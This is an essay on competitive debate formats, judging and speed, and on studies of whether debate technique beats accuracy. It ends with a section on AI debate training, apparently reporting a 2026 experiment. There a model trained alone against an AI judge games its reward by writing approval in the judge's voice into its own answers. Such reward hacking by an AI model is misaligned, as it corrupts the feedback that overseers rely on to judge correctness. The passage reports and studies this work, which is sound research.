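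Brooks thought CEDA had kept its promise about speed. After ten years, a general audience could still at least understand its debaters, while their rivals had become much faster. CEDA also used two topics a year instead of one, so students spent less time on research. It had become the more popular kind of debate.

But CEDA had never worked out what it wanted apart from slower speech. "Talk slower and use humor" was hardly a new theory of argument, Brooks wrote. Some judges still rejected what Brooks's teams said as "an NDT argument", after the rival tournament, without explaining what was wrong with it, which made it hard for students to know what rule to follow. Brooks also found CEDA's evidence and analysis poorer, perhaps because its debaters had less experience and coaching.

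Brooks wanted to combine the strengths of both kinds of debate by having a single national body certify judges and assign them at random. Judges would say in advance how delivery affected their decisions, and would not read evidence after the round except to settle questions of ethics. Random assignment would have been a big change from a system in which Brooks had seen debaters prefer a first-year graduate student, just out of competition, to the author of one of the best argumentation textbooks.

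CEDA instead adopted a single policy topic for the whole year in the 1996–97 season. It now describes itself as the main national association for college policy debate, and it chooses the topic with the National Debate Tournament's committee. The Towson team had just won CEDA's championship when hostile commentators called its fast speech mad in 2014.

A smaller college association in the Midwest has a more drastic remedy. Half its judges are not debate coaches, and a judge can give both teams a loss if neither argues as a public advocate should. Normally, one team still wins when both speak too fast. Because these judges can give both teams a loss, a team can't protect itself by matching its opponents' speed.

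### Lincoln-Douglas kept the clock

The National Forensic League (now the National Speech & Debate Association) adopted Lincoln-Douglas debate in 1980, according to Copeland (2002), in *About Controversy*. Lincoln-Douglas topics ask for a value judgment, so debaters need less evidence about the effects of a policy. McCrady remembers that supporters considered the format different from policy debate in both style and substance, and that people frowned on speed at first, but that this changed under the pressure of competition.

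By about 2000, fast debaters were presenting five or six main arguments instead of the usual three. One judge from around that time estimated that a third of the final affirmative speeches heard over two years contained none of the topic's major terms. The judge also thought that some students spoke fast to make up for feeling inferior to policy debaters. Other students later specialized in tricks, which are short arguments that win only if an opponent misses them.

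The new format changed the subject of the debates, but judges still kept a flow and one side still had too little time. The table shows the point in each format when a side has the least time to answer what its opponents have said since it last spoke.

| Format | Opposing speech (minutes) | Time to reply (minutes) | Minutes to answer per minute available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, school | 13 | 5 | 2.6 |
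| Lincoln-Douglas | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Public Forum, as proposed in 2002 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Public Forum, now | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Big Questions | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| British Parliamentary | 7 | 7 | 1.0 |

These ratios are only a rough guide, because a speaker may also have to return to points from earlier in the debate. But they suggest one reason Lincoln-Douglas didn't stay slow. Adding two more arguments about justice helps a debater in much the same way as adding two about trade.

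### Public Forum and the ban on expert judges

In November 2002 the League announced a one-year trial of another event, invented by the South Dakota coach Donus Roberts. In *NFL's New Debate Division*, Roberts (2002) explained that the event was needed because only about 600 of some 1,700 member schools took part in policy debate, and the number was "falling precipitously". Another reason he gave was that the League had nothing to offer television, because policy and Lincoln-Douglas debaters often spoke too fast and used "code-words" that ordinary people didn't understand.

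The new event, at first called Controversy, would have a different topic every month, such as whether airline pilots should carry guns in the cockpit. Teams would not propose plans. The final speech would last one minute and cover one issue, and anyone who argued a second issue would lose the debate. A speaker who won every issue could still lose for failing to communicate.

The boldest rule limited who could judge. Roberts wanted librarians, business people and other citizens who vote and sit on juries, and wanted to exclude college debaters, former debaters and coaches who weren't classroom teachers. James Copeland, the League's secretary, who had coached national policy teams for 25 years, supported the ban, compared it to keeping lawyers off juries and said it would stop the event from turning into policy debate. Copeland thought strikes and preference ranking had left policy debate with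 a few elite judges deciding rounds between elite teams.

Chad Henson, a college policy debater who coached Lincoln-Douglas, was insulted by the new rules. In *The Controversy*, Henson (2002) complained that under them "anybody qualified to judge debate is unqualified to judge Controversy," so students would get no useful advice from people who had debated at a higher level. Henson also noted that other formats recruit new judges from their former competitors, but anyone who competed in Controversy would become an ex-debater and be ineligible to judge it. Tournaments would have to keep finding new volunteers.

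The ban lasted less than a year. In September 2003 the League's council made the event permanent and named it Public Forum. The council now "strongly encouraged" community judges but set "no specific rule against any type of judge", according to the minutes in the National Forensic League's *The Rostrum* (2003). It also redefined the final speech as a persuasive restatement of why the team had won.

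Experts had started work on the event well before then. Durkee (2003) wrote that "new debate events spawn new theoretical arguments" in *Ted Turner Debate*, an article named after another of the event's early titles. Durkee thought the National Forensic League had given debaters little idea of how judges would decide. By November 2003 the League's *Rostrum* (2003) carried an advertisement for a textbook of more than 200 pages, which covered note-taking and the analysis of new topics. A retired California coach had predicted that summer camps would soon teach the event and that a class of expert judges would follow. One camp, advertising in the League's *Rostrum* (2009), claimed the 2006 Public Forum runners-up as former students but didn't specify what they had studied there.

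Other parts of the design have survived. The National Speech & Debate Association still forbids plans and counterplans in Public Forum, although debaters may suggest general solutions. Each team now speaks for 13 minutes, two more than in the original proposal but half as long as in school policy debate. By Bodnick's count, critical theory was much rarer in Public Forum than in policy debate.

Public Forum debaters still face pressure to compress their arguments. The NATO case that consisted largely of sentence fragments came from a Public Forum round. Judges completed those fragments in their heads, which Roberts's librarian probably couldn't have done.

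### What can a lay judge prevent?

A lay judge restrains speed because an argument that the judge can't follow gets no credit. The judge doesn't need a theory of debate to enforce this, and debaters can't easily argue their way around it. Jargon fails for the same reason, so a team gains nothing by saying only "extend the turn" to a parent who is judging.

Lay judges are much less effective against a false claim stated in plain English. They may know no more about the topic than the debaters do, and Roberts's rules told them to reward good communication. Lay judging therefore replaces one kind of technique with another, because teams gain less from adding arguments and more from sounding sensible.

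Mixed panels are a possible compromise. The retired California coach described final rounds at the state tournament in which four coaches and three lay judges decided policy and Lincoln-Douglas debates. A team needs four of the seven votes, so it can win without a lay judge only if all four coaches vote for it. This gives teams a fairly strong reason to make their arguments understandable to lay judges.

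Inexperienced judges can also make simple mistakes, especially when the rules are new. In Public Forum, a coin toss can let the side opposing the topic speak first. An early critic who had tabulated results at nine tournaments reported that each had at least one ballot that left serious doubt about which team the judge meant to vote for. At three of the tournaments, teams with enough ballots to advance didn't, because a judge explained that the other team should have won. The critic also described an experienced judge who made this kind of mistake and gave the win to the side that had clearly lost.

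### Big Questions and the judge's own opinion

Students have debated Big Questions, a format about science, philosophy and religion, since 2016. The John Templeton Foundation paid for it and wanted a contest "accessible to the public in style and format". The format was partly a response to the complaint that debates seldom reached people's deepest beliefs. Its rules, described in the NSDA's *Student Format Manual*, also deal with several of the tactics used in policy debate.

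Debaters can expect members of the public as judges, and the association advises them to speak at a conversational speed. It also warns that these judges are unlikely to treat every unanswered argument as true, so debaters should use an ordinary person's sense of which arguments need an answer. Officials automatically give a loss to anyone whose case is off the topic, whatever the judge prefers. The negative has to argue that the topic is false, so it can't win just by finding faults in the affirmative's case.

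The most unusual rules require judges to write down, before the debate, which side they lean towards. After the debate, they write reasons why each side may have won before choosing a winner. For example, a judge who believes in free will would have to set out the best case a debater made against it. NSDA says these steps reduce the effect of bias but don't completely remove it.

This might help with a judge who has ruled out one side in advance, as some judges did in the paradigms Fishback quoted. But it does little about persuasive delivery, because judges still answer the ballot question "Who did the better debating?" and may take tone and pace into account.

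The format grew quickly, with over 600 events and 17,000 student participants in its second year, according to the John Templeton Foundation. Schools could earn money for their teams by holding an event with at least ten students and three rounds. These grants ran through the 2024–25 school year, and the NSDA's *Rostrum* (2026) still invited topic suggestions after that. The foundation's *Big Questions Debate* also credits the format with making students more open-minded. Neither the participation figures nor the claim about open-mindedness shows whether debaters have kept to a conversational speed or whether judges choose the more accurate side.

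### American parliamentary debate

American colleges set up parliamentary leagues in the 1980s and 1990s, partly as an alternative to formats that relied on huge files of evidence. Debaters learn the topic shortly before the round and don't read prepared quotations. This format should favour general knowledge and quick thinking over research and memorized arguments.

Some judges' published statements nevertheless resemble those of policy judges. In *Judge Philosophies*, a collection of statements by parliamentary judges, the director of forensics at Texas Tech reports voting for "structural indictments of debate" about as often as for policy proposals. The collection also describes Ben Mann, who directed debate at the University of Utah, as comfortable with kritiks, theory and counterplans. Another judge wants kritiks to have "terminalized impacts", meaning that the debater should trace the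 harm to its final result. A judge at a 2019 college tournament who had debated in both formats was "okay with speed" (NCCFI, 2019).

These statements come from individual judges and don't show how common such views are. Customs also differ between circuits. In *Judge Philosophies*, Alyson Escalante, who debated for two colleges, distinguishes local circuits that emphasize communication from the more technical national circuit.

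Still, the statements help explain why a surprise topic is a weaker safeguard than it seems. A team can't research a plan it hasn't heard, but it can spend all year preparing general kritiks and theory arguments. When the topic is harder to research and these arguments are still allowed, debaters have more reason to use them. Judges and organizers can resist these arguments, as some parliamentary leagues did with kritiks.

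### How British Parliamentary debate is judged

The main rule in British Parliamentary debate is that judges reason as an "ordinary intelligent voter". According to the world championships' handbook, this voter starts without an opinion on the topic and "isn't convinced by sophistry, deception or logical fallacies".

The standard makes some American tactics unattractive. An ordinary voter who hears that the affirmative should win because the negative did not answer one of its claims will probably want to know whether the claim was true. A voter choosing a policy on prisons would be puzzled to hear that a team should lose for violating a theory of fair debating. Judges can still give weight to an unanswered claim, but they must first consider whether a sensible person would believe it.

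The speaking order also helps because the two sides alternate, so nobody faces two opposing speeches in a row. Each team must also beat the other team on its side, which gives it a reason to develop an important argument better than that team did.

In British Parliamentary debate, the judges confer after the speeches, then announce the result to the debaters and explain it. American policy judges on a panel normally vote separately. A British Parliamentary judge who has missed an argument, or who wants to reward a clever trick, has to defend their view of the debate to colleagues who also heard it. This should catch some individual mistakes, but it is less likely to catch one that the whole panel shares. A confident judge may also persuade the others of a poor decision. One experienced judge says that in a close debate an eloquent colleague could plausibly justify a wide range of results.

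The handbook's standard is weakest on facts. Suppose the topic is whether to close most prisons, and a speaker says that a pilot scheme in Denmark cut reoffending by 40%, a figure the speaker has invented. Judges can reject a claim that contradicts common knowledge, such as that Denmark has more prisoners than China. But an ordinary voter doesn't know the results of Danish pilot schemes, and nobody in the room may look them up. Opponents can say that 40% sounds high, but it is often safer to say that Denmark is unusual, which lets the false figure stand.

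British Parliamentary debate does not use cards, so speakers cannot mislead judges with them. But it also lacks the main way of catching an invented fact. In an American policy round, opponents could demand the source of a claim, and the speaker could lose for failing to produce it.

Debaters don't improvise everything they say in these debates. They can prepare general material long before the tournament, although organizers restrict outside help once they have announced the topic. One competitor prepared for the world championships with a file of arguments and examples that an AI chatbot had written. She recalled reading some of it word for word in a debate about a common currency for the Pacific Alliance, a Latin American trade bloc. She still had to check the file for mistakes beforehand and decide which parts fitted the debate.

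### Speed and the word "structural"

British Parliamentary debaters also learn what judges like. A former champion of the world's largest tournament, who chaired its final as a judge the following year, remembers two fashions. In 2021 and 2022, debaters spoke very quickly and made a barrage of hard-to-follow arguments. From 2019 to 2023, they liked to call their reasons "structural", even when the reasons weren't.

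A structural reason, in the academic sense, comes from how an institution works rather than from the people who run it. For example, politicians who face an election every two years have a reason to prefer quick results, whoever they are. This is a stronger argument than saying the present minister is impatient, because it should still apply after the minister leaves. If judges learn to give structural reasons more credit, debaters can earn it by finding a cause that is built into the institution, but it is much easier to announce "three structural reasons" and then give three ordinary ones.

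The former champion thinks both habits spread because judges rewarded them. This account is from memory, and no count of speeches or measured speaking rates supports its dates. An older debater's memories fit the part about speed. In 2021, this debater remembered fast world-class speakers from eight to twelve years earlier, but none as fast as American policy debaters, and suspected that standards at the top had since declined.

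If the dates are right, the handbook didn't prevent the fashion for speed. Most of the judges were experienced debaters, who could follow rapid, dense arguments that an ordinary voter couldn't. They may have credited what they understood without asking whether the imaginary voter would have understood it. The fashion apparently passed, whereas policy debaters have been speaking fast for more than fifty years.

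The former champion blames the pandemic, when typing notes on a computer became normal and judges could record more of a fast speech. So far this is only a plausible guess, but new rules may soon test it. In 2026 the main Australasian and Asian tournaments in this format banned electronic devices in every round to prevent cheating with AI, and the world championships planned to follow. If typing made fast speeches worthwhile, debaters should slow down when judges take notes by hand.

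### An argument about whether debating harms thinking

In 2021 an event in the British Parliamentary format prompted members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, to argue online about whether to encourage competitive debating. One critic feared that debating would bring bad reasoning habits into the movement and attract people who had them.

The critic mainly complained about Goodhart's law, saying that debaters had optimized for winning until many policy rounds were no longer about the topic. The critic remembered that even in slower school debates, some opponents relied on terrible studies because nobody could effectively challenge the methods, and others kept an argument obscure until the last minute so that there was no time to answer it. The critic also worried that speakers might come to believe what they were saying.

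A former British Parliamentary debater, who had judged more than competed, replied that most of these tactics belonged to other formats. The debater said the ordinary-voter standard was designed to be hard to exploit, and that a judge who applied it wouldn't reward them. Looking through recent world championship finals, the debater found only one in which the speakers came close to debating about debate, and its topic was whether university debating had done more harm than good.

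The critic then watched four British Parliamentary debates at double speed. They looked less obviously distorted than policy debates, but the critic doubted that they really were. The critic admitted in a note to not knowing how common debating about debate was in this format. Neither side had a large sample, and teams have the most reason to behave well in finals, where they have an audience.

The debater conceded three faults. With only 15 minutes to prepare, teams argue with very little evidence. Judges sometimes reward phrases that merely win applause, though they aren't supposed to. And debaters rarely admit losing a point, because it is safer to say that they would win "even if" their opponents were right about it. The debater thought people mostly dropped such habits outside competitions, while the critic thought the habits could damage a community that depended on honest discussion.

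The debater's strongest defence of debating was that it had taught them to repeat an opponent's case accurately, find good arguments against cherished beliefs and identify the disagreement on which a decision depended. It had also taught them to distrust persuasive people. Much better debaters had convinced the debater of a claim, and others had then argued just as convincingly for the opposite.

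That is a useful lesson for a student, but it supports the critic on another point. If skilled speakers can be equally convincing on both sides of a question, a listener's conviction is poor evidence about which side is right. Debating can therefore teach people to think more carefully even though they shouldn't trust its results. The two disagreed mainly about how far the problems of one format carried over to another. The critic didn't oppose every form of debate, and the debater didn't recommend it as the best way to learn these things.

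### Which restraints lasted?

Rule books and minutes show what organizers required, but the evidence for how debaters then behaved is weaker because it comes mostly from people's memories.

| Restraint | What documents establish | What people recall |
|---|---|---|
| Slower delivery, CEDA | CEDA adopted a year-long policy topic in 1996 | Debaters still spoke more slowly in 1983 |
| Value topics, Lincoln-Douglas | The rule survives | Speed was unwelcome at first but common by about 2000 |
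| Lay judges only, Public Forum | The League dropped the ban on experts in 2003 | Coaches disagreed about whether it would work |
| No plans, Public Forum | The rule survives | |
| No prepared quotations, American parliamentary | Some judges accept speed and kritiks | Technical teams overwhelmed beginners from 2016 to 2020 |
| Ordinary-voter standard, British Parliamentary | The standard survives | Debates stay on the topic, but speed was fashionable in 2021 and 2022 |

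Most of the rules that lasted are ones anybody can check. A judge can tell whether a Public Forum team has proposed a detailed plan, and an organizer can announce a topic 15 minutes before a debate. It is harder to tell when a speech has become too fast, or when a judge has stopped thinking like an ordinary voter. Limits on speed and on how judges think depend on the judges' own habits, and many judges are former debaters who became good at the style that used to win.

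Lay judges don't have those habits, so they restrain speed well when they judge. But they are hard to keep, because ambitious students want judges who can appreciate their skill, and a successful format produces new experts every year. Public Forum's founders foresaw this problem and wrote a rule against it, but they dropped the rule when they made the event permanent.

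## Do the results show that technique beats accuracy?

Tournament results can't directly show whether technique beats accuracy. Most debate topics have no known answer, so nobody can count how often judges voted for the wrong side. For this reason, experiments on AI debate often use questions with known answers.

The final of the 2022 National Debate Tournament came closer than most debates to having a right answer. Dartmouth proposed limiting the exemptions from competition law that some airline alliances have, partly to make flying greener. Michigan replied that global warming is good because it would help Siberian farmers, give access to rare minerals in Greenland and strengthen Canada's economy enough to stop Quebec from seceding. According to the National Debate Tournament's *Alumni News* (2022), these arguments decided the debate, which Dartmouth won by four votes to three.

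The judges split four to three on which team had argued better, not on whether warming is good for the world. Climate scientists would be unlikely to split so evenly on that, and all seven judges may have thought warming a disaster even though three voted for Michigan. The side with the more accurate claim about warming also won, though narrowly. We can't tell from one debate how much accuracy usually matters, even when we have a fair idea of which side was right.

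### Winning on both sides

Teams switch sides, which gives a better clue. If a topic were true and judges always voted for the accurate side, the affirmative would win every debate. Every team that argued each side four times would then finish with four wins and four losses, however good it was.

Real results are very different from this. The Michigan team that lost the 2022 final had won all 40 of its preliminary debates that season. Teams normally argue each side about equally often, so it probably won about 20 debates in favour of the topic and about 20 against it.

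Michigan was exceptional, but the same pattern appears across a whole season. In *Introducing the Logit Score*, Hanes (2017) analysed 5,313 preliminary debates among 510 college policy teams in 2014–15. Hanes ranked the teams by their season results, then checked how often the higher-ranked team had won. The table compares that rate with two hypothetical extremes, assuming that the topic has a single right answer.

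| | If accuracy decided every debate | If skill decided every debate | 2014–15 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debates the affirmative won | All or none | About 50% | 52.5% |
| Debates the higher-ranked team won | About 50% | Nearly all | 78–79% |

The last figure is somewhat inflated, because Hanes calculated the rankings from the same debates they were supposed to explain. It also ranges widely, from 57% when the teams were almost equal in the ranking by wins to 96% in the most lopsided debates. Still, knowing which team is better helps far more in predicting the winner than knowing which side each team is on. Hanes estimated that a negative team had to be only two or three percentiles stronger than its opponents to have an even chance of winning.

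William Halstead reached a similar conclusion about sides in a much older study of 1,320 debates, published in 1940. He found no general advantage for affirmatives or negatives. *Variables That Affect Success in Debate* (Shelton, 1983), a master's thesis that reviews earlier research, quotes his finding that one side might have a slight advantage on a particular question.

So results mainly measure skill, but accuracy can still matter, because in policy debate the two sides aren't strict opposites. The affirmative chooses its own plan, and Dartmouth's plan for airlines was new in the final. Another team on the same topic could have proposed breaking up a technology company, and Michigan could consistently believe that one of these plans was good and the other bad. A strong team can pick a plan it can defend honestly and look for real faults in everybody else's, so in principle it could be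 right in all 40 debates.

British Parliamentary debate offers a cleaner comparison, since every room in a tournament round debates the same motion. If accuracy decided the results, the same side should win in nearly every room. But organizers try to choose motions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so an even split might only show that the motion was balanced.

"Skill" also includes more than technique. Better teams do more research, and some of them probably win because their claims are more accurate, whichever side they are on. To separate technique from accuracy, a researcher could follow a single plan through a season and have experts rate the claims on each side. If strong teams won just as often with badly supported claims as with well-supported ones, that would be evidence that technique explained their wins.

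### Does speaking faster help?

In 1979 Janet Vasilius and Dan Destephen found no support for the idea that teams do better at tournaments if they speak faster, read more evidence or use more jargon, which many debaters took for granted and the two researchers had expected to confirm. They also found no support for their hypothesis that these three habits go together. Shelton quotes their conclusion that delivery, "at least in quantitative terms, may be of little importance". Vasilius and Destephen also suggested that the amount of evidence might not matter much when a judge has to decide immediately.

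This result doesn't rule out the view that fast teams win by overwhelming their opponents, because the benefit of a tactic can be hard to detect in this kind of study when everybody uses it. Height is an enormous advantage in becoming a professional basketball player, but it is a much weaker guide to which professionals are best, because nearly all of them are tall. By the time of the 1979 study, policy debaters had been speeding up for a decade. If every team at a tournament speaks at between 250 and 290 words a minute, the fastest gets only 16% more words than the slowest, and differences in research and judgment could easily hide the benefit. A team that spoke at 150 might lose badly, but there would be few such teams to study.

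James Benson did find a difference in evidence when he compared a wider range of debaters. He reported in 1971 that championship debaters used about 25% more evidence than those with at least a year's experience, and nearly 60% more than novices. This doesn't prove that the extra evidence won debates, since championship debaters were better at most things. The choice of teams matters because champions may use more evidence than beginners even if good teams all use similar amounts.

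Adaptation could also hide an effect of speed. A team that speaks quickly to a former debater and slowly to a parent may gain with both judges, but its average speed will look unremarkable. An experiment could test for the effect by having the same debaters argue the same case at two speeds before similar judges. Without such an experiment, the 1979 result is a good reason to doubt that the fastest team at a tournament usually wins, but it gives little reason to think that a slow team would do just as well.

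Judges' ballots don't show whether technique beats accuracy either. Shelton collected 42 debates from a 1983 tournament at Northwestern, where judges rated speakers on analysis, reasoning, evidence, organization, refutation and delivery. These ratings identified the winner a little over 60% of the time, which is surprisingly low given that the same judge rated the speakers and chose the winner. Winners didn't score significantly higher than losers on delivery.

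Earlier research by Judee Burgoon, which Shelton also reviews, found that debaters rated highly in one category tended to be rated highly in the other five. Judges may have formed an overall impression and then chosen ratings to match it. If so, a high score for evidence doesn't mean that the evidence persuaded the judge.

### How often do judges agree?

Dartmouth won the 2022 championship with 18 of the 27 votes in its five elimination debates. It won two of the earlier debates by three votes to two, and wouldn't have reached the final if one judge in either had voted differently. Michigan won every vote in its three elimination debates before the final. Panels agree when one team is clearly better, but differences between judges matter a great deal when the teams are close.

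Barnes, in *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges*, measured agreement more systematically at an elite British Parliamentary tournament in 2014. Sixteen of the world's best teams debated before panels of three well-known judges and, in the same rooms, panels of three lay judges. Barnes recruited 40 lay judges from a college's staff and students. None had experience of competitive speaking, and Barnes gave them about half an hour of instruction. Every judge wrote down a ranking of the four teams in the debate before discussing the ranking with anyone.

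Four teams make six pairs, and Barnes counted how many pairs two judges ranked in opposite orders. Dividing Barnes's averages by the number of comparisons gives the following rates of agreement.

| Judges | Agreement about which of two teams did better |
|---|---|
| Two experts on the same panel | 67% |
| Two lay judges on the same panel | 64% |
| Two random rankings | About 50% |

The experts weren't significantly more consistent than the lay judges. In 20 debates, no panel of experts began in complete agreement, and about 30% of the panels disagreed severely.

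Disagreement limits how reliable these first impressions can be, because when two judges disagree about a pair of teams, at most one is right. If they agree on 67% of pairs and are correct every time they agree, the average judge is still right only about 84% of the time. That figure covers only which team debated better, and judges who agreed on every pair could still all believe the same false claim about prisons.

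Discussion might correct some of these mistakes. The experts' first rankings were further from the panel's final decision than the lay judges' were. Barnes suggests that the experts may have discovered something important in the discussion or talked themselves out of better first impressions.

After discussion, the lay panels' decisions were fairly close to the experts'. In 44% of comparisons, the two rankings were identical or differed only in the order of one pair, and they were never close to opposite. But if the lay panels had decided the tournament, two of the four finalists would have finished eighth and ninth.

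Educated people with no training mostly agreed with the experts. This is encouraging because it suggests that the experts weren't applying conventions known only to insiders, as a policy judge might appear to do by voting on a dropped argument. But the lay judges had no more access to the facts than the experts did, so a confident speaker could have misled both.

Evidence from outside tournaments is a little more encouraging. *Rhetoric That Shifts Votes*, an exploratory study of 37 televised debates on Danish political issues, compared audience polls taken before and after each one. It suggests that debaters whose arguments are fair and thoughtful are likely to win. The audiences voted on the issue itself, which may have made them harder to impress with technique. But a fair and thoughtful argument can still be wrong, and the polls couldn't show whether people had moved towards the better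 policy.

Teams' scores are also inconsistent. Hanes (2018), in *Testing a New Ranking Method, the Logit Score, with Simulated Tournaments*, found that a college team's speaker points varied more from round to round than average points varied between teams. The standard deviations, which measure the typical spread around an average, were 0.67 and 0.54. If these variations follow a bell curve, a team that is better than its opponent by one standard deviation of ability will outscore it only about 72% of the time. Hanes didn't separate debaters' good and bad days from judges' different standards. In either case, an upset is weak evidence that truth beat technique, because chance alone would produce many upsets.

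### Position, gender and other influences

Some influences on a verdict, such as speaking order, have little to do with accuracy. Barnes found that the last team to speak against the motion tended to do better than average, and the first team to speak for it tended to do worse. The pattern was stronger among lay judges, so experts' habits probably didn't cause it. Barnes also found the same pattern in seven years of results from the same tournament and at the 2014 world championships. If accuracy explained these results, organizers would have had to keep choosing motions that were wrong. It seems more likely that the last team benefits from hearing everyone else first.

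American policy debate may be different. According to Shelton, Sidney Hill found in 1973 that neither the side of the topic nor a speaker's position significantly affected the outcome.

Gender is another test, because tournaments don't give women the less accurate side more often. Emma Pierson, writing in the Monash Debating Review (2013), analysed 35,062 speaker scores from 14 European and world championships and found that men scored an average of 1.2 points more per round than women. Men also had more experience, and each extra year was worth about 1.8 points, but experience explained only part of the gap.

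Pierson then looked at 17 judges who had scored debaters at both championships in 2013. Judges who favoured men more at one event tended to do so at the other, which suggests that their preferences affected the scores. The group is small, and Pierson considers the evidence for biased judging much weaker than the evidence for the gap.

Victory Briefs' *New Evidence on Gender Disparities in Competitive High School Lincoln-Douglas Debate* shows a similar gap in wins. At 89 national tournaments between 2011 and 2016, women were about four percentage points less likely than men to win a preliminary debate. The gap was 5.7 points in the first two rounds, which tournaments pair at random, and about half as large later, when debaters meet opponents with similar records. Having a woman judge made no measurable difference. The gap is another effect of skill if women lose more often because they have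 had less coaching or experience, but if judges are biased, it is an effect of neither skill nor accuracy.

Other influences on decisions are harder to interpret. William D. Brooks reported in 1971 that decisions at five of six tournaments were related to the distance between the judge's school and the debaters' schools. Hill later found that judges were, if anything, harder on nearby teams from their own district, perhaps because of local rivalries. A Texas Tech thesis, *The "dirty slate"* (2005), found signs of political bias in parliamentary tournament results and in a survey. These effects can change a close decision, but none would explain how a team wins all 40 of its preliminary debates in a season.

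### Debaters start to believe their own side

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, did have an answer key, but only for facts related to the debate topics. They studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four British Parliamentary tournaments in Munich, Rotterdam, Amsterdam and London, the last two held online. Tournaments assign sides at random, so any later difference in beliefs between the two sides must come from the assignment.

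The debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, after their 15 minutes of preparation, and after each debate. For a motion to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement, for example, they estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel, did their country more harm than good. They could win money for accurate answers. They also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the debates in other rooms, and divided money between charities.

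The two sides began with the same average beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were seven percentage points apart, each leaning towards whatever helped its case. Their predictions about which side would win in the other rooms also differed by six points. Both gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly equivalent to a two-centimetre difference in average height between two groups of people. Before the debate, the effect on donations was too small to be statistically significant.

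An hour of listening to the other side did little to bring debaters' views closer together. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to five points, but the gap in confidence, which was measured again only at the online tournaments, was eight points afterwards. Neither change was statistically significant. Debaters could name more arguments for the other side than before, so they had been listening. About 80% of the remaining gap in factual beliefs was still there on the second day.

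Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference, but the gap in factual beliefs was less than half as large among debaters with above-average experience as among the others. The more experienced debaters were still just as overconfident about their side. They may have learned through debating to separate a useful claim from a true one, or people who could already do this may have kept debating for longer.

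The effect was about a fifth of the average size in laboratory studies, and debaters did not leave each round converted to their assigned side. But a speaker who sounds sincere may believe their side's case only because they were randomly assigned that side 15 minutes earlier. Schwardmann and colleagues also found weak evidence that speakers scored slightly higher when they already held beliefs that suited their side. If that is right, judges slightly reward conviction, which depends partly on which side the tournament assigned.

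The same study offers rare evidence of how much judges know. At the online tournaments, judges answered the factual questions too, and their answers had a 69% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65% for the debaters. The questions were obscure, and both groups would have done better by answering "50%" to every question, which would have given them a 75% chance under the payment formula. Nobody asked the judges again after the debate, so we don't know whether hearing both sides made their answers more accurate.

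### Is debate good for students?

Defenders of debate often point to what students learn from it. Since at least the 1940s, researchers have studied whether debating improves critical thinking. An *Evaluation Report* on a university debate programme says that "strong empirical and testimonial evidence" shows debate teaches valuable skills, and that many evaluations have linked it to the goals of higher education. These links are hard to interpret because students who choose to debate may already have been better at reasoning or more interested in school. A fair test would compare them with similar students who wanted to debate but couldn't.

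Even if debate benefits students as much as its supporters believe, that wouldn't show that judges choose the more accurate side. Law students learn a great deal from mock trials, in which the defendant is fictional and there is no true verdict to find. A student who spends a month researching health insurance may understand it much better, even if the judge votes for a false claim that the student forgot to answer. Losing that debate may even teach the student to listen more carefully. A test of critical thinking measures how the student has changed, so someone would still have to check the claims about health insurance to find out whether the verdict was right.

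## Do AI debaters trained against a judge develop similar tactics?

AI systems trained to win debates develop some tactics that tournament debaters would recognise, such as bluffing, quibbling and saying more than they need to. But in a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, training with an opponent led to more accurate answers than training without one.

The main worry is judge hacking, in which a debater wins the judge's approval through features of an answer that do not make it more correct. The judge in these training experiments is another language model, because people could not supply nearly enough verdicts in time.

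### Alice, Bob and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems. The abbreviation stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a method in which one AI system's verdicts serve as another's reward. Each debate went as follows:

1. The model, in a role called Alice, solves a problem and gives a final answer.
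2. The same model, in a role called Bob, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and Bob gets the rest.

If six of the eight votes go to Alice, for example, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward in each role, while the judge stays the same.

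The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge, so for most of the experiment the judge was assessing a model that was better at math.

For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without Bob, using the same judge. In a third version, they replaced the judge with an answer key. They expected this to give roughly the best possible result, but an answer key is available only where someone already knows the answers.

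| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, with the judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, with the judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, with the answer key | 77.3% |

On 1,000 problems, Alice would get about 47 more right after training with the answer key than after training alone with the judge. Debate gained 21 of those 47, or about 45%.

When Alice trained alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. When it trained with Bob, accuracy levelled off and stayed high. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more useful than the two extra percentage points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

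Rewards can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right both early and late in training.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions the judge accepts | 65 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions the judge accepts | 6 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Judge's correlation with the answer key | 0.74 | 0.20 |

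The last row is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the judge always agrees with the answer key and 0 when its verdicts are unrelated to the key. The numerator is the number of correct acceptances times the number of correct rejections, minus the product of the two error counts, and the denominator is a scaling factor. For the first column, this is (65 × 24 − 6 × 5) ÷ √(71 × 29 × 70 × 30), or 0.74. In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained alone and stayed stable for much longer when Bob took part.

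The exact size of debate's advantage is less certain. The comparison rests on three training runs without Bob, four with Bob and only one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they admit this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

### What Alice learned without an opponent

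When Alice trained alone, it learned to include the judge's approval in its solution. Its answers included comments in the voice of the judge, or of Bob, who wasn't taking part. This happened about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%.

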